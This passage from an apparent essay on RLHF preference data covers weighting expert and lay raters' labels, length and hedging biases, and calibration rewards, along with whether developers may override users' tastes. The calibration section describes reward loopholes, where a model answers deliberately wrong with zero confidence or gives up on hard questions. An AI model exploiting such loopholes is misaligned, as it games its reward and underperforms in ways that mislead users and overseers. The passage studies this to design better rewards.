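Fact-checking help wouldn't change Joan's taste for length, because that taste doesn't rest on a false belief that a quote could correct. If most raters are like her, the help will barely reduce the length effect in their labels. A developer who still wants shorter answers would need a separate justification, such as saving users reading time.

Raters may also still prefer a confident tone after fact-checking. If two answers both say that the bridge opened in 1937, but only one adds "probably", the quotes confirm the date in both. They don't show whether the model's certainty was justified, or whether it would have sounded just as certain about a wrong date. A rater who likes directness can therefore choose the flat statement without making a factual error. If many raters do this, their choices train the policy to drop "probably" even when its answer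 is a guess. Preventing that would require checking how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy over many questions, which a rater can't judge from a single pair.

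## When should expert labels count for more?

Instead of helping raters check facts, a developer can hire people who already know the subject and make their labels count for more. Suppose a user asks how to take a new blood pressure tablet. A 150-token answer gives only the instructions, and a 400-token answer adds an explanation of how the drug works. Three lay raters choose the long answer, and a cardiologist chooses the short one.

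A doctor who prefers the shorter of two answers may have noticed that the longer one gives an outdated dose. Or both answers may be correct, and she finds the longer one tedious because it explains something she has known since medical school. Her label is the same either way, so giving it extra weight could train the reward model on her medical knowledge or just on her taste.

### How the weight decides the label

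In ordinary training, every comparison counts once in the loss. To favour experts, the developer multiplies the loss on each expert comparison by a weight w. With three lay votes for the long answer and one expert vote against it, the reward model fits this pair best by predicting a probability of 3/(3 + w) that raters choose the long answer. The score gap is then ln(3/w). The last column below assumes β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities.

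| Expert's weight | Predicted choice of the long answer | Long answer's lead | Best policy favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | +1.10 | the long answer, by about 59,000 to 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | neither |
| 5 | 38% | −0.51 | the short answer, by about 165 to 1 |

The expert needs a weight above 3 to reverse the result. Some developers merge the votes into a single label before training. The expert still needs the same weight to win, but merging removes the losing votes from the data, so the reward model learns from a narrow win as if it were unanimous.

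Experts' overall influence depends on their share of the labels as well as the weight on each label. If experts supply 5% of the labels and each of those labels counts five times, they account for about 21% of the total weight.

When a task has a right answer and raters make their errors independently, each vote should ideally be weighted in proportion to the log odds that the rater is right. Suppose a cardiologist prefers the short answer and three lay raters prefer the long one. If the cardiologist is right 90% of the time, her vote gets a weight of 2.20. If the lay raters are each right 70% of the time, their votes get 0.85 each, or 2.54 together, so they narrowly outvote her, and the long answer has a 59% chance of being right. Lowering the estimate of lay reliability by five points, to 65%, reduces their combined weight to 1.86 and reverses the label, with the short answer now having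 a 58% chance of being right.

Raters who share a false belief don't make independent errors. If all three lay raters trust long answers for Maya's reason and therefore always vote together, their second and third votes add no information. At 70% reliability, their combined weight should then be 0.85 instead of 2.54, and the short answer has a 79% chance of being right.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

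A developer usually doesn't know how reliable each rater is. The Dawid–Skene method, named after two statisticians who published it in 1979, estimates reliability from the labels themselves. A simplified version for comparisons has four steps:

1. Label each pair with the majority's choice.
2. Count how often each rater agrees with those labels, and treat that share as her reliability.
3. Work out the labels again, weighting each vote by the log odds of the rater's reliability.
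4. Repeat the second and third steps until the labels stop changing.

This method is good at finding a rater who clicks at random, because she agrees with the others only about half the time. It can go badly wrong when most raters share a taste. For example, three lay raters and an expert might judge 100 pairs and all agree on 60. On the other 40, the lay raters prefer a padded answer and the expert prefers a concise one. Scored against the majority labels, the lay raters are 100% reliable and the expert is 60% reliable. Her weight falls to 0.41, theirs rise to the maximum the method allows, and the labels never change.

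*RE-PO* (2025) applies a similar scheme to MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons, and estimates a separate reliability for each of its 227 raters. Policies trained this way did better on a general benchmark than policies trained with ordinary direct preference optimisation, and a second automatic judge gave similar results. Because the judges were language models, the gain doesn't show that the raters with low estimated reliability had been careless.

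*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) estimates raters' reliability from how their labels vary together, and reports that the same analysis can identify a minority group within the crowd. A developer who finds such a group should check what its members prefer before giving their labels less weight, because they might be the experts.

Filtering out unreliable labels also helps less when raters really want different things. In simulated control tasks, *PrefMoE* (2026) found that a filter for corrupted labels gave limited protection as the number of raters grew and their preferences became more varied. A reward model with several specialised parts that could learn different preferences separately performed better. Its advantage over a single-part version was negligible with 10 raters but substantial with 100.

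### Using a few expert labels well

Experts are expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered specialists $250 an hour to label difficult answers. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of long research reports, Hwang, Naik and colleagues paid five experts an average of $31 an hour, and ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. One such ranking would cost about $25 at the lower rate and $200 at the higher one.

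To spread the cost of expert labels, a developer can use a small set of them to calibrate a much larger set of lay labels. Suppose experts and lay raters both judge 200 pairs. When the lay majority chose the longer answer, experts agreed on 72 of 120 pairs, or 60%. When it chose the shorter answer, they agreed on 72 of 80, or 90%. The developer can then label new pairs without experts, treating each lay majority for a longer answer as a 60% label, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, and each majority for a shorter answer as a 90% label, which corresponds to a gap of 2.20. Because the 60% estimate comes from only 120 pairs, it could be off by about nine percentage points either way.

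Another way is to route to experts only the pairs where they are likely to make a difference. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) models a rater's expertise as a multiplier on the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, and this multiplier can vary by question. If one option's true score is 1.0 higher, a rater with a multiplier of 3 chooses it 95% of the time, and one with a multiplier of 0.3 chooses it 57% of the time.

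They tested routing with four simulated raters who specialised in different situations. Always asking the most expert rater, rather than a random one, raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 for balancing a pole and from 259 to 890 for teaching a simulated figure to walk. Each average comes from five runs, and the pole results varied widely. They also gave the algorithm the most expert rater for each comparison in advance, whereas a developer would have to estimate who that was. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and Wray, 2023) adds the cost of asking each rater, and its algorithm decides both when to ask and whom. It outperformed the simpler strategies tested.

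A developer who sends experts only the pairs on which lay raters disagree will miss the errors that those raters share. If three raters all mistake padding for care, for example, they will agree, and no expert will see the pair. The developer should therefore also send experts a random sample of the pairs on which lay raters were unanimous.

A developer can also decide whose labels count by specifying a jury. For questions about cancer treatment, it might choose three oncologists and nine patients. If 20% of oncologists and 70% of patients prefer the longer answer, this jury would give that answer 57.5% of the votes on average. A jury of nine oncologists and three patients would give it 32.5%. The arithmetic is the same as for weighting labels, but the developer has to state openly which groups it includes and in what proportion.

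### Does the expert know more or want something else?

Reliability weights, calibration and routing to the most accurate rater all assume that each pair has one right label. Under that assumption, when an expert and a lay rater disagree, one of them must be wrong, and the methods attribute the error to the rater with the lower estimated reliability. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's simulated raters all shared the same true reward, so their disagreements could only be errors, but real raters can also disagree because they want different things.

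In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why raters disagreed in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed substantively on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%.

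The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. If Maya and another rater disagreed about a long answer, "verbosity" would be a fair description of the disagreement even though Maya's choice rested on a false belief. The figures show that raters often disagree about length, but not how many would still disagree if they knew the same facts.

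Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models favour one answer almost as decisively when raters are divided as when they agree. Their alternative model predicts each answer's average reward and how much raters' opinions of it vary. Given one pair that strongly divided raters and one that didn't, it identified the divisive pair 61.5% of the time on MultiPref, compared with 45.8% for an ordinary reward model. Both models were equally good at predicting individual choices. A developer could use the new model to decide which pairs need a closer look, although it doesn't show whether raters disagree because of differences in knowledge or taste.

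Asking the same rater again separates carelessness from a settled view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers that used remembered information about a user, then repeated some of the comparisons in a later session. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. On SciArena, a site where scientists compare answers about scientific literature, researchers made the same choice 94% of the time after at least two weeks (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, *SciArena*, 2025). The tasks were too different to attribute the higher consistency to expertise.

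A rater who disagrees with both the other raters and her own earlier choices is a poor source of labels on any view. A rater who disagrees with the others but repeats her own choices might have a different taste, better information or a stubborn false belief. To find out which, the developer can repeat the two-stage test, showing lay raters the cardiologist's reasons instead of quotes. If they still want the explanation after learning everything the cardiologist knows, giving the cardiologist's label extra weight overrules their informed preference.

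MultiPref would be a good dataset for trying this. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each of its pairs has two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. All four annotators also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. A developer could check whether the two groups disagree more about truthfulness or about helpfulness, and whether their disagreements grow with the difference in length between the two responses.

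### Experts like longer answers too

Extra weight for experts will reduce the length effect only if experts favour length less than lay raters do. Researchers' votes on SciArena suggest that they do, though they still favour it somewhat. The length coefficient in a Bradley–Terry model was 0.141 on SciArena, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena, which is open to everyone. If the two coefficients are on the same scale and combine as a weighted average, giving researchers half the total weight would lower the effect from 0.25 to about 0.20, and using only their votes would lower it to 0.14.

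The difference may not come from expertise. SciArena converts its answers to plain text in a standard format, and its users ask about research papers, so the answers and questions differ from those on Chatbot Arena. The researchers' responses to citations are better evidence of expert knowledge. They favoured answers whose citations supported the text (+0.155) and marked down answers with irrelevant or contradictory ones (−0.154). Users of Search Arena, a similar site for general questions, rewarded supporting and irrelevant citations almost equally (0.29 and 0.27).

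Clinicians also tend to choose the longer answer. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians who compared answers to their own medical questions. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters and the others 3,804, a difference of roughly 100 words. But length had almost no effect on the clinicians' choices once the researchers controlled for formatting and which model had written each answer.

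Wu and colleagues conclude that length itself has little effect on how clinicians judge quality. However, some models tend to write longer answers than others. If clinicians prefer those models partly because their answers are longer, the analysis can mistake an effect of length for an effect of the model. Separating the two effects would require comparing long and short answers with the same content.

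Experts sometimes have good reason to choose a longer answer. Among the 153 preferences that clinicians explained, about a third cited depth and detail and about a fifth cited accuracy. On SciArena, a review of 200 votes involving o3, the top-ranked model, found that o3's strengths included fuller explanations of the cited papers and more comprehensive coverage. But these experts asked their own questions and wanted answers for their own work. A clinician's preference for an answer that lists every exception to a treatment guideline may not predict how much a patient wants to read.

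There is less evidence on hedging. The *MedArena* analysis covers length, headings, lists, bold type and citations, but not expressed confidence. Giving expert labels more weight could lead a reward model to favor either more hedging or less. A cardiologist who knows that trial results conflict may prefer a hedged answer, while one who knows that the evidence is solid may find "probably" misleading where a lay rater sees only caution.

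### Experts on what?

An expert on whether an answer is accurate may not be an expert on how it will strike its reader. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared replies from oncologists and from GPT-4 to questions cancer patients had sent their doctors. Three other oncologists and a panel of 20 patients rated the replies. These are the results for 1,893 exchanges about treatment decisions.

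| Rating | Doctors' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate, according to oncologists | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| Great or excellent empathy, according to oncologists | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| Great or excellent empathy, according to patients | 70.3% | 16.9% |
| At least moderately trustworthy, according to patients | 93.3% | 50.7% |

The oncologists thought GPT-4's replies were more empathetic than the doctors', while the patients found the doctors' far more empathetic. A developer who gave the oncologists' labels extra weight on every quality would train the policy to write in a way that these patients found less empathetic. But the patients' trust was a poor guide to accuracy. They trusted GPT-4's replies far less than the doctors', although the oncologists found only a one-point difference in how often the two were fully accurate.

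Trained judges of communication can also differ from the crowd. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined replies that experts considered dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding, whereas no two experts disagreed in this way. The paper suggests that the crowdworkers lacked nuance or overlooked the context. That criticism is fair if their task was to apply the experts' categories, but a crowdworker who felt that a reply was kind may have accurately reported how it would come across to her.

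Expertise can affect which errors raters find without changing which answers they prefer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about medication. All three preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. The beginner found factual errors in 45.7% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%. Reweighting the three raters could therefore change the combined error labels a lot, but would change almost nothing about the combined preferences. The advanced evaluator found errors in fewer answers than the beginner did, so seniority alone is a weak basis for setting weights.

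Self-declared expertise is even less reliable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Local students with relevant training scored 80.8%. A developer should test would-be experts on questions with known answers before giving their labels extra weight.

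Even experts may not share a standard. The five experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* gave matching verdicts on only 55% of pairs, if a tie and a preference count as a disagreement. One expert's rankings followed her own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another cared much more about whether citations supported the claims. A single weight on expert labels would average these standards without anyone deciding how much each should count.

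### Experts on accuracy, users on style

An attractive compromise is to let experts judge accuracy and users judge style:

reward = a × experts' accuracy score + b × users' style score

Suppose experts rate a curt answer 1.0 higher on accuracy than a friendlier answer with a minor error, while users rate the friendlier answer 1.5 higher on style. If the weights on accuracy (a) and style (b) are both 1, the friendlier answer wins by 0.5. If a is 2 and b is still 1, the curt answer wins by 0.5. Under the compromise, experts judge accuracy and users judge style, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for better style.

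Some qualities need both expert and user judgments. The oncologists in the cancer study rated almost all replies about treatment as fully complete, whether a doctor or GPT-4 had written them. The patients rated 88% of the doctors' replies at least moderately complete but only 65% of GPT-4's. The oncologists were looking for clinically important omissions, while the patients were judging whether the reply had dealt with their questions. Hedging also needs both kinds of judgment, because "probably" makes a claim about the evidence and sets a tone. Experts should judge whether the doubt is justified, and users should judge whether the wording conveys it clearly.

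A developer needs separate ratings of each quality to make the compromise work, because an overall choice doesn't show how the rater judged each one. In one part of *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, experts rated each quality of the reports separately and then ranked the reports overall. On questions in their general area, their overall rankings matched an automated score for coverage on 25% of pairs, while their direct ratings of coverage matched it on 58%. Users should rate style on answers of equal accuracy, so that their trust in the content doesn't influence the rating.

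The developer also needs a way to choose a and b. It could tell some users what errors the experts had found, ask which answer they would rather have received, and pick the values that best predict their choices. A fair test would check on new pairs whether the combined score predicts informed users' choices better than either group's overall preferences do. For errors that could injure someone, a fixed minimum standard of accuracy may be safer than any choice of a and b.

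### What each view would weight

On the measurement view, a label should count for more when the rater is demonstrably better at judging the quality that the task defines. A cardiologist's labels deserve extra weight when the task is to give correct doses. But if the task is to explain a drug to someone with no medical training, she may be less reliable than a lay rater at judging whether the explanation succeeds, and her impatience with background information would then be an error like any other.

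Under the actual-preference view, expertise alone is no reason to count a rater's labels for more. If raters stand in for users, their labels should be weighted to match the mix of users. That supports relying on clinicians for a tool that only clinicians use, and on patients for a tool that patients use, even if those patients know little about oncology.

On the informed-preference view, experts are useful for what they know, and their preferences don't deserve extra weight in themselves. The best procedure is to give lay raters the facts and record their new choices. When that would cost too much, expert labels can count for more instead, but only where experts and lay raters disagree because of what the experts know. The compromise fits this view well if informed users' choices determine a and b.

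The role-standard view supports deferring to experts on accuracy and on professional duties, such as which warnings a patient must receive. It doesn't give experts the same authority over length or manner, because an assistant that advises the public has a different role from a colleague at a medical conference. Patients have as strong a claim as doctors to help set the norms for length and manner.

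## May a developer override a genuine preference?

Suppose Joan knows that long answers are no more reliable, has taken her time, and still wants the 400-token answer. Omar has an equally settled taste for flat statements. He knows the model's guesses about dates are right only 60% of the time, but he would still rather read "It opened in 1937" than "It probably opened in 1937", because hedging irritates him. Neither is making a mistake that more information would correct, so a developer who trains against their tastes needs some other reason. That reason might be harm to Joan or Omar, harm to other people who rely on the answer, the assistant's duty not to mislead, or the developer's freedom to decide what it offers.

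### What full information leaves in place

Gabriel objects to following the preferences that people's choices reveal because of self-harm and adaptation, and also because people have preferences about how others should behave, some of them malicious. Full information helps people who harm themselves through ignorance, but not those who are severely impatient or who want to hurt themselves, and it does nothing about malice. Gabriel cites Hume's view that a fully informed person who reasons well about means can still have any end, and concludes that a system that follows informed preferences may still need limits on what it does.

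Joan's taste isn't malicious, and she can read the extra 250 tokens in less than a minute. But when she works as a rater, her autonomy doesn't entitle her to decide what strangers read. The case is harder when the person with the taste is also the user who reads the answer, so from here on Joan and Omar are users.

### Harm to the person who holds the preference

Overriding people's preferences for their own good is paternalism. One objection to it is that Joan knows what she wants the background for and the developer doesn't. She might be preparing a lesson. The developer also saves money when answers are short, so Joan has reason to be suspicious if it claims to be protecting her time.

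Another objection applies even if the developer is impartial and knows best. In *Laundering preferences*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, Goodin (1995) draws on the philosopher Stanley Benn's idea of a person as someone with projects. On this account, respecting people means leaving them free, within limits, to form and pursue their projects. Managing Joan's reading fails to respect her in this way, even if it saves her time.

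Goodin looks for grounds for disregarding a preference, either in the person's other preferences or in the reasons for counting preferences at all. He calls this laundering. He is mainly concerned with cruel and degrading preferences, but his five grounds can also be tested on milder preferences.

| Ground for disregarding a preference | Joan's taste for length | Omar's taste for flat statements |
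|---|---|---|
| The choice misrepresents the preference | No, because the preference is genuine | No, for the same reason |
| People agree to give up meddlesome preferences if others do too | Only if she wants long answers for everyone | Only if he wants flat answers for everyone |
| The person wishes not to have the preference | Only if she regrets the time she spends | Only if he wishes he could tolerate doubt |
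| It conflicts with something else the person implicitly wants | Weakly, since she needs time for other things | More strongly, since he needs true beliefs |
| It conflicts with the sympathy that makes preferences matter to us | No | No, unless he enjoys seeing people misled |

Goodin uses an example from Gerald Dworkin to show how a preference can conflict with an implicit want. A driver is vividly aware of the risks but refuses to wear a seat belt. Because the driver needs his health for whatever else he wants to do, Dworkin expects to find an inconsistency somewhere in the driver's reasoning, and thinks this deeper preference for health can justify disregarding his refusal.

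True beliefs are useful for almost any purpose too. If Omar asks about a dose, he presumably wants the right dose more than a crisp sentence. But he already treats the model's unhedged statements as only 60% likely to be true, so the wording doesn't give him a false belief. This argument for overriding his preference applies only if he sometimes forgets to discount what he reads. It is weaker still for Joan, because if saving her a minute justified overriding her taste, saving time would also justify interfering with most hobbies.

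Goodin thinks this kind of paternalism is gentler because it appeals to preferences people already have and only disregards a demand, without forcing anyone to do anything. He adds that people may later be grateful for it. A developer could test this by giving Joan short answers for a month and then asking whether she wants the long ones back. Given Gabriel's point about adaptation, she might have got used to having less, so she should see both versions again before she decides.

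### Harm to people who rely on the answer

Gabriel also mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. James Fitzjames Stephen objected that every action affects other people. Goodin explains that Mill hadn't denied this, but was concerned with damage to interests that ought to count as rights. A developer who appeals to harm therefore has to say which of those interests would be damaged.

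Excess length rarely harms an interest of that kind. If Joan forwards her long answer to a colleague, he can see at once that it is long and can skim it, stop reading or ask for a summary.

Unwarranted confidence is harder to notice. Suppose Omar asks whether his mother's tablets can be crushed, and the policy answers with a flat yes that has only a 60% chance of being right. Omar discounts the answer, but he forwards it to his mother, who takes it at face value. She never chose flat statements, and she can't tell that this one is a guess, so she doesn't know to ask for less confidence. Almost anyone would agree that she has a right not to be misled about her medicine.

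An overconfident policy can lead users to act on many wrong claims. Suppose users act without checking whenever they think a claim is at least 80% likely to be true, and the policy makes 100 claims that each have a 60% chance of being right. If it convinces users that each claim is 90% likely, they act on all 100 without checking, and about 40 are wrong. If it conveys the actual 60%, they check before acting.

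Some evidence suggests that a model's confidence passes to its users. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their own decisions when an AI system's certainty was high than when it was low. The difference was only about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and the cases where the system was more certain may simply have been easier.

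These reasons depend on an answer's effects, so they have exceptions for both length and confidence. Padding in instructions for stopping heavy bleeding could lead to someone's death, while a confident prediction about a football match rarely hurts anyone.

### The duty not to mislead

On the role-standard view, an assistant might plausibly also have a duty not to create false beliefs, even harmless ones. Omar can waive this duty for himself, since he knows how to read flat statements, but he can't waive it for his mother.

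The duty still leaves a lot of room for taste. "It opened in 1937. I'd say 60%" and "It may perhaps have opened in 1937, at a guess 60%" make the same claim about probability. The first sounds more assertive, and Omar can have it without anyone being misled. "It definitely opened in 1937" makes a stronger claim than either.

Words that make a claim sound more confident often also raise its stated probability. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested explanations in hedged versions with words such as "might" and "possibly", neutral ones with "likely", and confident ones with "definitely" and "without doubt". It assigned the tone at random, whether or not the explanation contained an error, which separates tone from accuracy. But "definitely" also claims a higher probability than "might", so readers who trust the confident version more may be responding to the stated probability, the manner or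 both. To separate these effects, a developer could keep the stated probability at 60%, vary only the manner, and ask readers how likely they think the claim is. The manner is a matter of taste if their estimates don't change, but it is misleading them if a crisp sentence raises their estimates to 80%.

Words also convey probability unreliably. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the same expression corresponds to substantially different levels of a model's internal confidence on different datasets. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that models don't rank such expressions consistently across datasets.

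Conventions for expressing certainty also differ between languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* reports that 80% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty were strong in Mandarin, compared with 42% in English, while most in Japanese were hedges. A rule requiring more hedging would therefore conflict with ordinary manners in some languages. Stating confidence as a number avoids much of this problem, provided the number is accurate.

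### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can train a model to state accurate probabilities by scoring each one against the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. These are the scores for a claim that is right 60% of the time:

| Stated probability | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
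|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

Stating 60% gives the best average score. Understating the probability by 30 points lowers that average as much as overstating it by 30, so the score doesn't reward underconfidence.

On its own, the Brier score has a loophole. A model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a probability of zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracting the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, its average reward is:

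p − p(1 − p) = p²

If the model honestly states the probability that its answer is right, an answer with a 60% chance scores 0.36 on average and one with a 70% chance scores 0.49. A deliberately wrong answer scores at most 0. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

Damani and colleagues tested their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They grouped answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as calibration error. Training for correctness alone gave an error of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%. RLCR reduced the error to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy, 62.1%. On six unfamiliar datasets, the error was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with training for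 correctness alone.

The most recent results are in *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), whose method makes the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is right, the model loses reward if the two differ. When the answer is wrong, it loses reward for having been confident in its reasoning. Lee and Lee trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems, then tested it on maths and other kinds of questions.

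| | Before training | Correctness alone | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: accuracy | 55.6% | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Maths: calibration error | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Other questions: accuracy | 51.4% | 47.2% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Other questions: calibration error | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

On unfamiliar questions, training for correctness alone made calibration worse than before training. RL-ARC did best, but its stated confidence was still off by about 17 points on average.

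The weight on the Brier score matters too. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that doubling it can reward a model for giving up on hard questions. An honest answer with a 40% chance of being right then earns −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. In one experiment with a small Qwen model, accuracy on hard questions was 21.0% with correctness alone, 20.3% with the normal Brier weight and 9.6% with double the weight. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the Brier score alone, accuracy fell almost to zero. The models tested had at most about 4 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

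Rewards like these limit what a model claims without restricting its tone. The developer can keep training on Omar's preference for crisp sentences while the calibration reward discourages overstated probabilities. Goodin distinguishes input filters, which leave certain preferences uncounted, from output filters, which rule out certain results however many people want them. Discarding Omar's choices would be an input filter. A calibration reward is more like an output filter, though it penalises overclaiming rather than forbidding it. Goodin favours input filters for degrading preferences because counting them is itself disrespectful. Omar's taste insults nobody, so that reason for discarding it does not apply.

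However, these experiments score only a stated number, on questions with checkable answers. A policy could write "60%" at the end of an answer that says "without doubt" throughout. To prevent this, a developer could have readers read the whole answer and estimate how likely the claim is to be true, then apply the Brier score to their estimates. This would be expensive, but it would measure what readers come to believe, which is what the duty not to mislead is about.

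### The developer's freedom to choose what it offers

A newspaper can limit its articles to 800 words without proving that readers who want more are mistaken. A developer can similarly choose a concise house style or penalize length in the reward, because nobody has a right to an answer of a certain length from a particular company.

But this freedom would also permit a house style of long, flattering answers, so it can't show that shorter answers are better. Gabriel notes that people aren't entitled to do everything that is in their interest, and gives stealing as an example. Similarly, a developer may profit from confident guesses, but its freedom to design a product doesn't entitle it to mislead people who rely on those guesses. This freedom is also a weaker justification when users have few alternatives, because Joan can't simply go elsewhere if every major developer trains against her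 taste.

### Whose taste replaces Joan's?

A critic could say that a developer who overrides Joan in the name of quality is just imposing its own taste. This charge is hard to settle from preference data, partly because, as Edelman and colleagues argue, a preference ranking records what people choose but not why, so a reasoned disagreement about values can look like a difference in taste. The developer therefore has to give its reasons separately, in a form that Joan and Omar can dispute.

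A developer's reasons for overriding a preference for length are often weak. "Padding is bad writing" is just another taste. Saving users' time is a better reason, but it doesn't apply to Joan, who wants to spend the time. The case against unwarranted confidence doesn't depend on the developer's taste, because such confidence could mislead Omar's mother whether or not the developer likes blunt prose.

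The developer's values still affect how it discourages overconfidence. Tan and colleagues tested several rewards that all favour stating the true probability but penalise errors differently. If a claim is 60% likely to be true, stating either 90% or 30% lowers the Brier-based reward by 0.09 on average. Another of their rewards is lowered by about 0.25 for stating 90% and about 0.08 for stating 30%. To choose between such rewards, the developer has to decide whether it is worse to mislead people into trusting a bad answer or into ignoring a good one.

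Publishing these choices stops the developer from presenting its own standard as the raters' preference. It also lets users object or leave. But publication doesn't fix a bad rule, and Omar's mother is unlikely to have read it.

Letting users set the length weight resolves most of Joan's complaint, because she can choose long answers without imposing them on anyone else. The developer still has to choose a default for people who never change the setting. Omar could have a similar setting for tone, but he shouldn't have one that makes the policy state 90% confidence when the evidence supports 60%, because he can't consent for the people he forwards answers to.

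Consultation can give the developer a standard other than its own. Goodin describes studies of Thai village meetings where people often voted differently on public works than they had said they would. Community values became more important to them during the discussion. Similarly, Joan might choose the long answer for herself but the short one as a default for everyone. A developer that asks only which answer she likes would not learn this.

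A vote can help settle a default length, where people's tastes conflict and no length suits everyone. A vote does less to justify false confidence. Goodin quotes the philosopher Richard Wollheim's observation that nearly all supporters of democracy think some laws shouldn't pass even if everybody favours them. If most users voted for confident guesses, the guesses would still be right only 60% of the time, and people who had no vote would act on them.
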